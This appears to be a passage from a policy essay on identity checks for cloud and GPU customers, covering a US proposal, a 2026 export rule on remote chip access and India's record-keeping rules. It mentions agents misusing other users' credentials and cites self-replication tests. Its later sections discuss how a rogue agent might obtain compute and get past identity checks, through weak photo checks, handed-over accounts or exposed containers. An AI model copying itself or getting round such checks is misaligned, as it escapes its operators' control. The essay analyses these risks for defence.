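The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized hosting, cloud and domain companies, asked the department to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the definition was so loose it could cover blog hosts and virtual private networks (VPNs). Slack, Duffy and colleagues noted in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the department meant to include content delivery networks and proxy services.

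The coalition's best point is that a rule about foreign customers would have meant some kind of check on every customer, because a provider can't otherwise tell who is foreign. The proposal itself required providers to use "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be American.

The two sides' cost estimates also differed widely. The department assumed that a check would take about 20 minutes and cost $39, and that between 25 and 1,837 companies would have to comply. It estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The coalition cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each review. That is probably a poor comparison, because somebody renting one GPU has little in common with a bank's corporate client.

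The cost of setting up the checks is a more serious problem. The department assumed that developing a programme would take two weeks of a manager's time, but one coalition member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million. The department expected each company to check 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year. If the member is right, setup alone would cost $1,000 to $10,000 per account in the first year.

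Sysdig estimates the computing in a free GitHub account at $15 a month, so even a $39 identity check would cost more than two months of the computing it protected. Automated checks should be cheaper, but some hosts might stop offering free computing to new customers instead.

The coalition also found no evidence that the checks would work. It quoted a presidential advisory committee, which concluded in 2023 that the checks "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign attackers and might enlarge the market for stolen identities. But the committee said nobody had shown it any rigorous studies of the trade-offs, so its conclusion and the department's are both informed guesses.

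The proposal seems to have stalled. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists it as under review since comments closed on 29 April 2024. The proposal rested on two presidential orders. A Federal Register (2025) notice, in the US government's official journal, records that the order behind the AI training reports was revoked in January 2025. The order behind the identity checks still appears in a Federal Register (2026) notice from March, so the department could presumably revive the identity checks.

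### The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips

The United States has also used its controls on chip exports to make cloud companies learn more about some of their customers. Since 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security had held that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced American chip could therefore rent one in another country. The bureau wants to prevent this, as it explains in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

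In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* allowed case-by-case approval of sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China and Macau. Applicants must describe the recipient's know-your-customer procedures for preventing unauthorised remote use, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Applicants must also list the intended remote users in certain countries.

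The newer rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out what triggers the need for a licence:

- Someone exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world.
- They know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies.
- Those companies have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

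"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores roughly 16,000, so the threshold is equal to about 750 H100s. Data centres that work together as one system count as one, so a provider can't stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work between buildings. Data centres that already provided this much computing to such companies have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027.

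A provider near the threshold therefore has to know where each large customer has its headquarters, who ultimately owns it and how much computing it uses across linked sites. A billing address isn't enough, because a company in Singapore may have a Chinese parent. A shell company, like the one Anthropic says MiniMax used, can hide that parent.

The rule has little to do with agents. It applies equally whether a person or a program starts the machines, and few agents would use 750 H100s. It also would not have affected OpenAI, which is an American company.

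India adopted a broader duty in 2022. Its national computer emergency team, CERT-In, told data centres, cloud companies and VPN services to record customers' verified names, addresses and contact details, their reasons for renting, and the IP addresses assigned to them. Companies must keep these records for at least five years. The assigned IP addresses are especially useful to a victim, who normally sees only the rented machine's address. Under the American proposal, companies would instead record the IP addresses customers used to access their accounts.

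### What a verified name says about an agent

Identity checks are most useful after an incident, if the operator rented the machines in its own name. If the moderator of DSEwiki had complained to Microsoft about the edits coming from Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft could have used a verified customer record to identify the company to contact. Large companies that pay by invoice are usually easy to identify without a formal check, so the checks help more with small customers who have a prepaid card and a new email address.

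Knowing Mira's legal name wouldn't help the provider tell whether she, her agent or a thief is using her API key. More frequent checks would confirm that Mira still owns the account, but her agent could go back to work as soon as she finished each one.

When an agent uses someone else's credentials, a verified name can point to the wrong person. If Hugging Face had verified the identities of the 14 users whose credentials OpenAI's agents held in July, it would have had the names of 14 people who weren't running the agents. Those users could have usefully confirmed that they hadn't made the requests, but Hugging Face would have needed only their email addresses to ask.

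An identity check can deter an operator that plans to misuse its own account, and it makes it harder to return after a ban. Phone and card checks at sign-up already do some of this. A legal identity is harder to replace than a phone number, although an operator can borrow or buy one, or form a new company.

### Whether an agent could pass the check itself

An agent acting against its operator's wishes might want an account that nobody else controls, but it would have to pay for the computing and pass any identity check on its own. The UK AI Security Institute tested some of these abilities in RepliBench (2025), a set of tasks based on what a model would need to do to copy itself to new machines and keep running there. The five models tested could set up machines at cloud providers but struggled with identity checks. The institute concluded that they didn't yet pose a credible threat of copying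 themselves, though they were improving quickly.

In December 2025 the institute reported that two newer models had succeeded in more than 60% of its self-replication tests, though it thought a real attempt was unlikely to work. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the early failures are weak evidence about what today's agents can do. A check that accepts a photograph of a document is probably easier to fool than one that compares the details with a government register or requires an in-person visit.

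An agent may not need to pass an identity check. A person can complete the check once and hand over the account, as ordinary customers do when they give a coding agent their API key. The agent can also use something a verified customer has left open, like the container on Modal. Identity checks can make it harder for an agent to open new accounts, but they don't protect existing accounts.

### Privacy, small hosts and displacement

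These checks reduce honest customers' privacy. The coalition points out that people under repressive governments may have good reasons to hide their names from a hosting company. Stored identity documents are also a target for thieves, and users can't change a leaked date of birth the way Hugging Face could replace the credentials that the July agents exposed. A provider can reduce this risk by having a specialist company do the check and keeping only the result. The 2024 proposal would have limited this option, since it required providers to keep the identifying information and a copy or description of any document they relied on.

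Small providers have less money for compliance staff and fewer customers over whom to spread the cost. The coalition warns that identity checks could also take money away from detecting attacks. A small GPU provider worried about agents would probably gain more from an engineer who looks for exposed interfaces and unusual outgoing traffic than from another employee who checks passports.

Customers who don't want to identify themselves can also move to a host that doesn't require it. The coalition expects American companies to lose business this way to foreign competitors, some of them less secure or more open to pressure from their governments. It has an interest in saying so, but something similar happened in India, where several VPN companies removed their servers rather than keep the required records. They kept offering Indian IP addresses from servers abroad.

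Few hosts can supply several hundred advanced chips, so customers who need that many can't easily avoid an identity check at those hosts. A threshold like the one in the November rule therefore makes sense for large training runs. But an agent that only needs to relay stolen files can use almost any cheap server in the world. Even if all American GPU providers demanded passports, such an agent could work from a host that didn't, and Hugging Face would still receive its requests.
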